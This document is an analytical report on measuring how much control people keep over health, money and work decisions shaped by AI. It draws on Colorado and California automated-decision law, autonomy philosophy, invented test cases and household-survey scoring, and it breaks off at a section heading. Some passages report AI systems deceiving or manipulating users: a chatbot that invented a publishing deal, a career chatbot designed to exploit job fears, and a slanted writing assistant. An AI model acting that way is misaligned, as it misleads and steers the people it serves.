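# Measuring whether people retain control over consequential decisions that AI systems shape

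## Consequential decisions and the ways AI enters them

Retained control is the extent to which a person can still determine an important decision, or contest and change it, once an AI system plays some part in it. Health, money and work are natural places to look for it, because software already gives advice, moves funds and sorts applicants in these areas, and a bad decision there can be hard to undo. Measuring retained control requires borrowing from several fields, including survey research on autonomy, experiments on how people use machine advice, the law of automated decisions, and economists' methods for building poverty indices.

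In this report, a consequential decision is one that has a large effect on a person's health, money, work or comparable interests, such as whether to have an operation. Choosing which film to watch does not qualify. Many decisions fall in between, and two American states have had to define the boundary in law.

### Two legal definitions

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI statute in May 2026, before the statute took effect. The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), defines a consequential decision as one about a consumer that bears on the person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation for something in a "covered domain". Decisions about price or terms also count if the worse terms are reasonably likely to exclude the person in practice. Employees and job applicants count as consumers.

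California's privacy regulator uses the term "significant decision". Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* gives the definition as a decision that results in the provision or denial of certain services or opportunities. (ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology, the legal name in both states for the software in question.)

| | Colorado | California |
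|---|---|---|
| Areas on both lists | Education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, health care | The same |
| Further areas | Insurance; essential government services and public benefits | None |
| What the software must do | Produce an output that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Replace human decision-making, or substantially replace it |
| Who must comply | Organizations of any size doing business in the state, nonprofits included | Businesses above a threshold, such as roughly $28 million in yearly revenue |
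| Duties on automated decisions start | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

The row on what the software must do makes the largest practical difference. Suppose an employer receives 400 applications, software scores them, and a recruiter reads the top 20 and invites five people to interview. Colorado's act applies because the score affected who got an interview. In California, it depends on how the recruiter reviewed the applications. According to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's note on the rules, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it alongside any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The software would fall outside California's definition if the recruiter did all of this for every applicant. It is less clear how the regulator would treat the 380 people whose files nobody opened. Zweifel-Keegan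 (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, describes California's bar as relatively high and Colorado's approach as broader. A survey that used only California's definition would miss a good deal of the software that shapes decisions humans then sign.

As of December 2026, businesses in California and Colorado do not yet have to comply with the main duties. California's whole package of regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, but businesses do not have to comply with the part on automated decisions until January 1, 2027. Colorado's act applies to decisions made on or after that date. The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on November 19, which count loan servicing and debt collection as financial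 services, National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports. Enforcement in Colorado may start later because the AI company xAI has sued. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

Neither list is safe to copy unchanged into a measure. Health care is on Colorado's list, but the Colorado General Assembly exempted organizations covered by the federal health-privacy law, including most hospitals, doctors and health plans, from nearly all of the act. The exemption does not extend to their employment decisions or to some notices to patients. The legislators also excluded activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so the act may not cover a bank's software that freezes an account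 on suspicion of fraud, even though the freeze can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

Legal definitions also change. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025) notes that the California Privacy Protection Agency simplified its definition of automated decisionmaking technology in May 2025 after broad criticism, which narrowed what the rules would cover. The agency also deleted its definition of "artificial intelligence" as no longer necessary, so the rules apply to any computation that meets the remaining definition, whether or not it is called AI. A score tied to the legal wording could therefore rise or fall from one year to the next even if nothing changed for the people affected. Researchers do better to take the domains from the statutes but set their own fixed test of what counts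 as a large effect.

### Ana's three decisions

A concrete case illustrates another limit that both laws share. Ana, an invented person with a bad knee, is considering elective surgery, meaning an operation she can schedule, postpone or refuse. She describes her symptoms to a chatbot and asks whether to go ahead. She has also entrusted her savings to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks in many steps without asking her at each one. It moves her money among funds, within limits she set when she signed up. She has also applied for a job. The employer's screening software gave her application a low score, and she received a rejection the next morning.

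Ana makes the decision about her knee with advice from a chatbot, and no surgeon will operate without her consent. It is unclear how closely her decision follows the chatbot's advice, which is her reliance on it, and whether she could tell good advice from bad. She may take the answer to her doctor and then make up her mind, using the chatbot as one source among several, or she may stop thinking about the question once she has the answer. Her signed consent form doesn't show which of these happened.

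Ana's savings are an example of delegation, in which a person hands over a decision, or its execution, to an AI system. She chose once, when she decided to use the agent and on what terms, and it has since made hundreds of choices that she will never look at. Her control over those choices depends on how well the limits reflect what she wants, whether she can follow what the agent is doing, and whether she can stop it before a loss becomes permanent. Delegation does not always reduce control. If someone never had time to manage her savings, an agent may manage them more in line with her wishes than she did.

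In the hiring decision, the employer is the decision-maker and Ana is the decision subject, the person an institution decides about. She chose to apply, but nothing after that was up to her. Her only remaining control, if any, is to contest the result through whatever rights of review the law gives her, and to use those rights she would normally have to know that software played a part.

Only the job rejection fits the two legal definitions. National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology* lists résumé screening and applicant scoring among the tools that California's rules may cover. Ana makes the choice about her knee herself, so it isn't an institution's decision about her access to care, and she also chooses what instructions to give the savings agent. The Colorado General Assembly also excluded technology that converses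 with consumers, provided that nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and that its use policy forbids using its content in them. A companion statute is more relevant to the surgery question. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes it as prohibiting anyone from presenting chatbot output as equivalent to licensed professional services. That limits what a company may claim about its product but doesn't directly address how heavily Ana relies on the answer. A measure based only on these statutes would cover just one of her three decisions.

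How AI enters a decision also depends on whose control is being measured. For the recruiter, the screening software is an adviser, and researchers could study the recruiter's reliance on it just as they study Ana's reliance on the chatbot. For Ana, the same software is part of an institution's decision about her. The recruiter might keep full control over the hiring while Ana has none, so researchers have to state at the outset whose control they are measuring. A single domain can also include more than one type of decision. If Ana decides to have the operation and her insurer then uses a model to decide whether to pay, her health domain includes both a decision she makes and one the insurer makes about her.

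### Control, autonomy and agency

Writers on this subject often use "control", "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably. Control, as used here, is the ability to determine a decision, or to contest and change it, in line with one's own aims. Autonomy is broader and means governing one's life by one's own values and reasons. Agency is the capacity to act on purpose and bring something about. Philosophers have rival theories of autonomy, but the everyday senses of these words are enough to show that a person can have one of the three without another.

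When the employer turned her down, Ana lost control over that outcome but kept her autonomy, since she still knew what work she wanted and why. With the chatbot, she can keep control but lose autonomy. Suppose that over several weeks it talked her out of caring about the hiking she used to love, and she then declined the operation. She controlled the decision, and it matched her aims that day, but those aims may not have been her own. Agency is the easiest of the three to keep. Ana exercised it when she filled in the application form, even though the form gave her no say over what happened next. A questionnaire that asks whether people "feel free to act" may therefore measure agency while its designers report the result as control.

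### Indicators, criteria, cutoffs and indices

Researchers can't observe control directly, so they look for indicators, which are observable facts that stand in for it. Ana's answer to a survey question is an indicator, and so is a log showing that she overrode her savings agent twice in March. A criterion is one condition that must hold for a person to have control in a domain, such as knowing that AI was used. A cutoff is the level at which a criterion, a domain or a person counts as passing. An index combines several indicators into a single number.

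The choice of indicator can determine the result. Under Colorado's act, an employer must tell applicants that it uses such software, but it can do so with a prominent public notice, for instance through a link close to the application form. Suppose Ana's employer posts a notice and she never sees it. If the criterion is that she knew AI was used, a researcher who checks the employer's website records a pass, while one who asks Ana records a fail. Her answer is the better indicator because the website only shows what the employer offered, though people forget notices they have read.

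Cutoffs bring in a different kind of judgment. Take four possible criteria for the work domain: that Ana knew software was used, that she received a reason, that she could correct mistakes in her data, and that she could get a person to look again. Say she meets three of the four. An index that weights them equally gives her

3 ÷ 4 = 0.75.

Ana counts as in control at work if the cutoff is 0.7 but not if it is 0.8, even though her situation is the same. No measurement can show which cutoff is right, because the choice depends on how much control people ought to have, so researchers who publish the score should explain their choice. It also matters which criterion is missing. If it is the human review, Ana may understand exactly why she was turned down but have no way to change the decision.

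### What experts expected, and what the public wants

Much of the public discussion of control over AI rests on opinion. The best-known example is a canvass of experts by the Pew Research Center and Elon University, reported in *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023). Some 540 technology developers, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists responded between June 29 and August 8, 2022. They were asked whether, by 2035, designers would be building bots and other AI systems so that people could "easily be in control" of most of the technology-aided decisions that matter in their lives. Of the respondents, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

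The split is a weak guide even to what experts think. Anderson and Rainie call the canvass nonscientific and the sample nonrandom, so the percentages describe only the people who replied. The replies also came in a few months before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had asked a chatbot of that kind a medical question. The yes answers may also mix hopes with forecasts. Elon University's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), the fuller web edition, describes the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that systems will leave humans in control. According to the same edition, the question was meant to draw out written comments.

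Those comments are more useful than the percentages because several contain testable claims. Pessimists argued that the companies and governments behind the dominant systems have little incentive to give individuals more say, and that people value convenience and mostly decline control when offered it. Paul Jones, an information scientist, pointed out that anyone can override a search engine's defaults but hardly anyone does. If he is right, a measure based on available options will give a much higher score than one based on their use. Optimists replied that customers will demand control and that firms will supply it to keep them. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University doubted the framing and expected people to ask which humans are in control. That question applies to Ana's rejection, since the employer may have gained control over its hiring while she still had none.

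None of this measures anybody's control, because the question was about how designers would build systems thirteen years later, not about any decision in the respondents' own lives. It also included no baseline, meaning the control people had, or would have had, without the AI system.

Pew has also surveyed the American public about wanting more control over AI. This survey has an advantage over the canvass because its answers come from the people affected, but it measures whether they want more control, not whether they have lost any. Someone who wants more control may have lost some, or may have as much as before and be more worried. Ana might tell a pollster that she is content if she never learned that software scored her application.

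Researchers will need a measure of control to judge in 2035 which side of the canvass was right. They couldn't do so at present, because "easily", "most" and "in control" would each need a definition and a cutoff. Suppose Ana has control over her surgery and her savings but not over the job. By a simple count, she is in control of most of her technology-aided decisions, which would support the optimists. A researcher who requires control in every domain would say she has lost it.

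## What counts as retaining control

Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about when a decision is a person's own, and their theories lead to conflicting conclusions about people who rely on AI. Defining control by a person's own aims doesn't settle what makes an aim her own, what options she needs to act on it, or how much protection from other people's power she needs to do so.

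Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, calls the same two matters authenticity and agency, using "agency" more broadly than usual to include having meaningful options. The distinction explains why governments and expert bodies that all promise to protect autonomy recommend such different things. A rule against online manipulation protects authenticity, while a rule that passengers must be able to overrule a driverless car protects agency. A company could obey either rule while ignoring the other, and a survey could measure only authenticity or only agency.

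### Aims of one's own

Most accounts begin with competence. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes it as involving capacities such as memory, imagination, planning and self-control. Someone who can't connect her choices to her aims isn't governing herself, even if nobody interferes with her. The paper adds the ability to sense when to go along with a tool and when to stop and question it, which matters especially with AI. For example, radiologists learn to notice when a patient hasn't held their breath during an MRI scan, and they pause the scan. AI systems mostly lack such warning signs. A doctor who is competent on her own may therefore be less competent with an AI adviser, because she can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

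Requiring people to be able to check AI advice would be too strict, because hardly anyone can check expert advice. Patients have never been able to judge a surgeon's technique, so by that standard no patient would ever have had control over an operation. Doctors require less when they assess whether a patient can consent. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) describes a well-known model with four abilities: expressing a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating what the decision means, and reasoning consistently. A patient can have all four without knowing how to perform the operation. A fair standard for someone who takes AI advice falls between these two. She needn't be able to check the answer, but she should know that it can be wrong and whom else to ask.

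A competent person may still be pursuing aims that are not her own. In 1971, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that whether a desire is her own depends on her attitude to it. If a smoker wants to resist her craving but smokes anyway, she acts on a desire that she disowns. The desire would be her own if she wanted it to move her to act. Gerald Dworkin offered a similar test but also required what he called procedural independence, which means that nobody has produced her endorsement by manipulation or deceit.

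Endorsement tests suit questionnaires because the researcher doesn't have to judge whether people's aims are good. Reath (1998) describes an approach in *Autonomy, ethical* on which any values are consistent with autonomy as long as the person accepts them on her own. Some rival theorists require that she be able to revise her values in light of objective standards, so a researcher who followed them would first have to decide what those standards are.

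The best-known objection to Frankfurt is that his account leads to a regress: the smoker's wish to resist her craving is just another desire, so it seems to need a further desire to endorse it, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt answered such worries by appealing first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no "restlessness or resistance" towards them. That may stop the regress, but it creates a difficulty for measuring the influence of AI, because someone whose mind a chatbot had changed completely would feel no restlessness.

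Under John Christman's historical test, how the person acquired the aim also matters. As Prunkl summarizes him, a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically, and for Christman that reflection includes how she acquired it. Ana, whose chatbot talked her out of caring about hiking, might be content to stay at home but still recoil when she reread the conversations. Prunkl concludes that observing what users do isn't enough to tell whether a system manipulates them. Researchers also have to give users a chance to reflect and then find out whether they stand by their decisions.

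Reflection is an imperfect test, though. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister argues that endorsement and non-alienation tests both have difficulty with some people, because someone can be alienated from a motive that is authentically hers. For example, a man whose father drilled thrift into him may resent how it was done and dislike the habit, yet still recognize that thrift is part of who he is. Christman's test would wrongly count thrift as not his own. The test can also wrongly count a motive as a person's own, because she judges it by her current standards, which prolonged persuasion may have changed along with the motive.

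### Options and other people's power

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options and independence from coercion and manipulation, as well as the right state of mind. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear. The man makes plenty of choices, but none of them matters to how his life goes.

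Critics reply that Raz confuses a person with her circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that governing oneself does not guarantee having more options. Someone may do the only thing open to her with complete conviction. This objection is fair if autonomy means self-government, but it is much weaker against the claim that control requires options, because nobody can determine a decision that has only one possible result. The harder problem with Raz's condition is deciding what makes a range of options adequate. Counting them isn't enough, because an investor who can pick from forty nearly identical funds has less real choice than a patient who can pick from surgery, physiotherapy and waiting.

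Options can also be insecure. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, considers someone who gets whatever she prefers, but only because a more powerful person allows it. If that counted as freedom, Pettit argues, people could make themselves free by ingratiating themselves with their masters, and could learn to like them or stop minding the flattery. He concludes that a free person's preferences must prevail without depending on anyone's favour. Suppose two rejected job applicants each get a recruiter to look again at a software score, one because she has a legal right to the review and the other because the recruiter is in a good mood. Their outcomes are the same, but only the first applicant could have counted on getting the review.

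One objection to Pettit is that people who depend on someone's goodwill risk losing control but still have it, since a kind master who never interferes leaves as many options open as no master at all. Pettit replies that such freedom is too fragile to count as freedom, because it disappears once the master changes his mind or the person becomes careless about pleasing him. Another objection is that everyone depends on somebody's goodwill to some extent. Pettit accepts that dependence comes in degrees and says that where to draw the line is a matter of judgment or stipulation. A researcher who adopts his condition will have to check what people are entitled to as well as how institutions have treated them so far.

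Relational accounts, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses under feminist philosophy, go further. Marina Oshana argues that autonomy consists partly in a person's standing among other people. On her view, someone who chooses a subservient life and wholeheartedly endorses it still isn't autonomous, because others have the final say over how she lives. The main objection is that this disrespects people who chose such lives for their own reasons, as a nun who takes a vow of obedience might. Designers of technology face a similar danger. *Design for Human Autonomy* (van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, 2025) cites work by van Grunsven and Roeser on products that help disabled people live as much like everybody else as possible. Such products may impose a norm on people who have their own ways of managing and their own idea of autonomy.

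Catriona Mackenzie treats autonomy as having three dimensions. Self-determination covers a person's freedoms and opportunities, and self-governance covers her competence and authenticity. Self-authorization means that she regards herself as entitled to decide and to answer for her decisions, which is harder when others don't regard her that way. Research on AI can easily overlook this last dimension. A patient may understand a recommendation, disagree with it and have every right to refuse it, and still think she isn't entitled to argue with a computer. Critics worry that if low self-trust counts as low autonomy, others will have an excuse to decide for people they have already discouraged. Mackenzie's account also doesn't combine the three dimensions into an overall judgment, so a researcher who wants a single score needs a rule for doing so.

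### Getting what one would have chosen

These conditions all apply to someone who makes a choice herself. Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, asked whether she has to be the one who makes it. Pettit reconstructs his answer from a 1983 article. Sen described an unconscious patient who would have refused a certain treatment. Her doctors believe that withholding it will reduce her chances of recovery, but they follow her preference. Although she makes no choice, Sen held that the doctors serve her liberty. "To see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate", he wrote, using "control" in the narrow sense of making the choice oneself. A person has direct control when her choice settles the matter, and indirect control when the matter goes a certain way because she would have chosen it.

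Whether delegation can preserve control depends on this distinction. If only direct control counted, Ana would lose control each time her savings agent bought a fund without asking her, and any measure would record hundreds of losses a year. She could regain control only by doing the work herself, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) observes that people give such a system a goal and some constraints because they can't specify every step. A driverless taxi would be useless to a passenger who had to dictate each turn. If indirect control also counts, the passenger keeps control of the journey as long as the car goes where she wants, and Ana keeps control of her savings as long as the agent follows her wishes.

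Following Ana's wishes has to mean more than producing results she likes. Pettit says a person's preference must be "decisive", meaning that she gets a result because she prefers it. This must hold whatever she prefers, so that if she had preferred something else, she would have got that instead. Suppose Ana's agent puts every customer's money in the same cautious fund, and Ana happens to be cautious. She is satisfied but has no control, because her money would have gone into the same fund if she had wanted to take risks. A researcher could test for control by changing the instructions on a trial account and checking whether the investments change too.

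Indirect control can work in several ways. An agent may follow standing instructions, or a human manager may guess what the client wants and expect to be dismissed for guessing badly. Pettit also allows for virtual control, in which the person takes no active part but would step in if results stopped matching her preference. This is probably the usual kind of control in delegation to AI, and it is easy to lose without noticing. A person who no longer checks the results, or wouldn't recognize bad ones, is relying on luck because she wouldn't know when to step in.

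G. A. Cohen, the political philosopher, accused Sen of counting cases in which a preference merely happens to be satisfied. Pettit doesn't defend Sen against this charge, but the requirement that preferences be decisive is meant to exclude such cases. Cohen also complained that Sen's language of "capability" suggested an "athletic" ideal, in which people live well only if they actively choose most aspects of their lives. Pettit replies that indirect freedom removes the problem, because a person can be free through other people's efforts. Cohen's complaint is still useful to survey designers, because a questionnaire that awards points for every decision a person makes herself would give the highest score to someone who never accepts help.

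Some decisions seem to require direct control. Most people would want to consent to their own surgery even if a model could predict their answer perfectly, but few would feel the same about the timing of a fund purchase. So it is reasonable to count both kinds of control, but researchers should record which kind a person has and ask which kind they wanted.

### Four test cases

The conditions come apart when applied to particular people. Consider four invented cases.

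- The willing delegator gives an AI agent her savings, with written limits. She reads a monthly summary and can withdraw the money within a day at no cost. A regulator supervises the company that runs the agent.
- The contented follower used to question the advice his health app gave him. For three years he has simply done what it suggests. He no longer has opinions about his diet or his medication, and he is happy with that. He could delete the app today.
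- The informed patient knows her illness well and understands how her insurer's software works. The insurer, relying on the software, will pay for only one of three suitable treatments, and she can't afford the others or appeal. The one on offer is the one she wants.
- The manipulated worker is a nurse who consulted a career chatbot. The training company behind it designed the chatbot to play on users' fear of losing their jobs, and after some months he signed up for one of its courses. Other courses and jobs were open to him. He feels entirely free, but he would be furious to learn how the company had steered him.

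| Condition | Willing delegator | Contented follower | Informed patient | Manipulated worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence (Buijsman and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Endorses the aim now (Frankfurt) | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Free of manipulation and coercion (Dworkin, Raz) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would accept how the aim arose (Christman) | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
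| Adequate options (Raz) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Free of unchecked power (Pettit) | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Social standing to decide (Oshana) | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Regards herself or himself as entitled to decide (Mackenzie) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would get what she or he preferred, whatever it was (Sen, Pettit) | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The delegator meets every condition, so delegation isn't in itself a loss of control. She would no longer meet them all if her bank had closed its branches and stopped serving customers who refused to use the agent. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues call this forced over-reliance, in which people have to depend on a system or face exclusion.

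The follower is closer to what they call passive over-reliance, where people stop acting for themselves out of overconfidence or weariness. He is the hardest case to judge. He may pass on Frankfurt's later view, since he feels no resistance to his motives, but he may fail on the earlier view because he has no attitude to them. We can't tell whether he would accept how he came to live this way. He is free to leave the company that runs the app, but he would follow any change it made to the advice, which gives the company considerable power over him. The table lists him as lacking indirect control because he has no view about his treatment, and so no preference for the outcome to follow. Someone might object that he still has a general wish to be healthy and that the app serves it. In that case he has only let the app choose how to pursue his own goal, and he looks more like the delegator.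 A researcher would need to find out whether he would notice if the app stopped serving that wish.

The patient gets exactly what she wants, so in standard consumer theory losing the other two treatments doesn't make her worse off. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, objects that this confuses her interests with her freedom. Whether losing the alternatives harms her interests is open to argument, but she clearly has less freedom than before. If she had preferred one of the other treatments, she wouldn't have received it.

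The worker would do well on almost any questionnaire because he has options, endorses his choice and gets what he prefers. His competence is unclear because he may reason well about the course while being wrong about why he wants it. Not everyone agrees that manipulation takes away his autonomy. Van de Poel and colleagues quote Klenk and Hancock, who hold that "an individual can be manipulated while being fully personally autonomous". On that view, the company has wronged him, but the decision is still fully his.

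No single condition excludes all three doubtful cases, but two together do: the person would have got whatever she preferred, and she would accept how she came to prefer it. The follower fails these two conditions only if he really has no preference left, so a cautious researcher would also test his competence.

### Adaptive preferences

People often come to want what they can get. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Jon Elster's book on the subject, *Sour Grapes*, is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Prunkl suggests that recommendation algorithms could create such preferences by selecting what people see, though she cites only early studies in support.

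Adapting preferences to circumstances is a problem for any theory that defines freedom as getting what one wants. Pettit gives the example of a prisoner who would rather be out. If getting what he wants were enough to make him free, the prisoner could free himself by learning to want to stay in jail.

It also makes survey answers hard to interpret. A survey might ask the informed patient each year how satisfied she is with her say over her treatment, from 0 to 10. In the year the insurer cuts her options from three to one, she wants one of the excluded treatments and answers 4. Two years later she has come to prefer the treatment she can have and answers 8. Her score has doubled, but she still has only one option. The same could happen across a population if institutions introduced automated decisions gradually enough for people to get used to them. The Relative Autonomy Index, a survey score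 based on people's reasons for acting, may have the same problem, because people can adapt their reasons too.

People's contentment can be real even when their options are limited. Sen discusses a disabled man who has come to terms with his condition and takes pleasure in small things. Sen doesn't dispute the man's happiness, but argues that it doesn't show whether he can move about freely. Researchers can likewise accept people's reports of satisfaction as true and record their options separately. When satisfaction and options don't match, researchers can look at what the person wanted before the options changed, if that was recorded at the time.

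### Decisions, domains and whole lives

So far the conditions have applied to a person facing one decision. Buijsman and colleagues argue that autonomy can also be specific to a domain, an area of skill or expertise such as medical diagnosis, so someone can lose it where AI supports her and keep it everywhere else. They don't regard every such loss as a problem. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may be better off if she produces better code with an AI assistant than she used to without one. They worry more about people losing the ability to judge decisions or control over their own values.

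Using AI might weaken people's control over a decision by eroding their knowledge of the task or by biasing their judgment. Financial professionals studied by Wessel reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to do their tasks unaided. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who classified medical images with help from a biased AI system made more errors in the direction of the bias than people who had no help. Their error rate stayed higher in a later task without the AI. Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media with a language model that was slanted for or against it, and the writers' own opinions afterwards leaned the same way. Only 10% detected the slant when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it contradicted them.

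Buijsman and colleagues infer that AI systems could shift people's values within a domain over time without their noticing. They suggest a modest condition for authenticity, that a person must be able to become aware of a change in her values, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. This condition is attractive for measurement because researchers could record someone's priorities before she starts using a system, ask again a year later, and show her the difference. But the evidence for lasting change is still limited. Vicente and Matute tested only one task after removing the AI, and the claim that such shifts build up over years is a hypothesis. Buijsman and colleagues also write mainly about skilled decision-makers such as doctors. A patient has no diagnostic skill to lose, so competence about her own health has to mean something else, such as knowing when to seek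 a second opinion.

Even a domain may be too small a unit for assessing control. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) examines choices that set the course of a life, using three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People opt when they face a life-changing decision as their own and know what they are giving up. They convert when something coercively moves them into a new outlook, and they drift when they enter a new life through inertia or a series of small steps. The terms describe how people enter a new life, so a life that someone drifted into may still turn out well.

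Ji argues that AI can produce an illusion of opting, in which conversion or drift looks like free choice. In one example, a chatbot spent several months praising the poems that a security guard in Guangdong, China, wrote in his spare time. It claimed to have negotiated an advance of 100,000 yuan from a publisher and told him where to go to sign the contract. Nobody met him there, because the chatbot had invented the deal. Ji regards this case as extreme and thinks a less dramatic kind is more common. A student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also reducing the number of simple programming tasks that beginners used to do. Nobody deceives her and each step is sensible, but the future she is aiming for changes along the way.

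This argument exposes a gap in measures based on the right to contest. As Ji points out, an applicant who appeals a rejection has already accepted that the job is worth having, and an appeal can't help her examine how she came to want it. But the argument is hard to test. Ji holds that the illusion can arise even when people have plenty of options and feel no pressure, so neither condition is evidence against it. Ji accepts that teachers, parents and job markets have always steered people too, but sees a distinctive danger in AI turning a vague ambition into a definite plan before the person has had time to test it. That could be true, but showing it would require a comparison with similar people who took advice from a relative or a careers office, and Ji offers no such data. Ji does suggest useful things to look for, including whether people compare alternatives, notice uncertainty, seek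 human support and revise their plans.

A practical measure can focus on domains while also drawing on evidence about single decisions and the course of a person's life. Single decisions are easiest to observe, and researchers can sample several within each domain. They should ask about the course of a life in surveys that follow the same people for years, because a single answer can't reveal drift.

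Most of the conditions hold by degrees, whichever unit researchers choose. Chai and Railton describe agency as a profile across several dimensions, each potentially continuous, and competence and options can be pictured the same way. Yes-or-no answers come from institutions that have to act. For example, a doctor must decide whether a patient is able to consent, even though understanding is a matter of degree. The right cutoff probably differs between settings. Van de Poel and colleagues stress that the scope of autonomy people expect varies between social settings, and it would be odd to demand as much understanding from someone choosing a savings account as from someone choosing an operation. Recording degrees first and applying a cutoff afterwards is safer, because researchers can't recover the degrees from pass-or-fail results.

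### Criteria that can be observed

The theories suggest the following criteria for any one domain. A criterion is marked "disputed" if at least one of the theorists above would reject it as a requirement.

- The person knows that AI played a part in the decision. Researchers can ask her and compare her answer with the institution's records or the software's logs.
- She knows that the output can be wrong, and she can either spot likely errors or say whom else she would ask. Researchers can test this with a mixture of sound and faulty advice.
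- The result would have been different if she had wanted something different. Researchers can vary the instructions given to an agent, or check which results an institution would have allowed.
- She can stop, reverse or contest the decision by right, without needing anyone's favour. Disputed: Pettit requires this, while Frankfurt's test ignores it.
- At least one other option was open to her that she could reasonably have taken. Disputed: Raz requires this, but a person can endorse the only course available.
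- She stands by her aim after learning how the AI system may have influenced it. Disputed: Christman requires this, Frankfurt looks only at her present attitude, and Killmister doubts that alienation always shows a motive to be foreign.
- She regards herself as entitled to decide, and the people around her treat her that way. Disputed: Mackenzie and Oshana make such standing part of autonomy, while others regard it as at most a help.
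- She made the choice herself. Disputed: Sen's unconscious patient suggests that this isn't necessary, though people may still want it for decisions such as surgery.

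## How development surveys score autonomy

Since the late 1990s, interviewers in dozens of low- and middle-income countries have asked women who makes the decisions in their households. Economists and demographers use the answers to score women's autonomy, but they still disagree about what the scores mean. Measuring people's control over decisions shaped by AI is a similar problem, because it also requires scoring someone's control over a decision that another party influences.

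### Who usually decides

The best-known questions come from the Demographic and Health Surveys, a series of national household surveys. Seymour and Peterman (2017), in *Understanding the Measurement of Women’s Autonomy*, put the coverage of the latest round at more than 40 developing countries. A woman hears a short list of matters, such as her own health care, large household purchases and visits to relatives, and says who usually decides each one. The interviewer records her answer as a code. The World Bank's data library shows a typical set of six codes:

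1. the respondent alone
2. the respondent and her husband or partner
3. the respondent and another person
4. the husband or partner alone
5. someone else
6. no decision made, or not applicable

The last code distinguishes decisions that were never made from decisions a person had no control over. If a family has bought nothing large for years, the wife has had no say over large purchases, but neither has anyone else.

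Researchers then have to choose which codes count as control. A UNICEF survey in Uzbekistan in 2021–22 included a question about who decides when the respondent can seek reproductive health care. The World Bank (2023) lists 3,601 answers, of which 1,542 were "mainly respondent" and 1,678 were joint decisions with the husband or partner. If only the women who mainly decide for themselves count, the score is

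1,542 ÷ 3,601 = 42.8%.

If joint decisions count too, it is

(1,542 + 1,678) ÷ 3,601 = 89.4%.

These are raw interview counts, not national estimates, but they show how much can depend on the treatment of a single code.

The argument for counting joint decisions is that a person benefits from having power over something that affects her welfare, even if she shares that power. A World Bank blog post on these questions treats a sole or joint say as a marker of agency for this reason. Many couples also want to decide things together. If only sole decisions counted, a woman whose husband takes no interest in their children would get the highest score for decisions about them.

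Seymour and Peterman object that a "joint" decision can be either a compromise or a capitulation. If a wife wants to see a doctor, her husband refuses, and after a long talk they "decide together" that she will wait, she may truthfully report a joint decision. Deciding with a mother-in-law may also be very different from deciding with a husband. And the answer doesn't show whether the woman wanted to take part. Vaz, Pratley and Alkire (2015), in *Measuring Women’s Autonomy in Chad Using the Relative Autonomy Index*, point out that a woman who doesn't care about large household purchases may be acting autonomously when she stays out of them.

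The question is probably better at finding people who lack control than at confirming that others have it. The United Nations Population Fund's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024), a guide to one of the UN's official statistics, says that a woman who decides about contraception alone or jointly is not necessarily empowered, but that it is safe to assume one who takes no part is disempowered. That assumption is reasonable for contraception, which affects her own body, but less convincing for buying a refrigerator.

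Spouses also give different accounts of the same household. Seymour and Peterman compared the answers of couples in rural Bangladesh and northern Ghana. They found that 75% of the Ghanaian couples agreed on who decides about agricultural production, but only 30% of the Bangladeshi couples did. Agreement in Bangladesh fell to 5% for daily tasks, although some of that disagreement may not be real. 84% of the men and 74% of the women said they decided alone, probably because each was thinking of their own tasks. *Farm Decision Making and Gender*, a survey design experiment in Ecuador, found that men claimed sole responsibility more often than women did. Spouses' answers diverged less when interviewers spoke to both, but large differences remained.

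### One set of answers, four rankings

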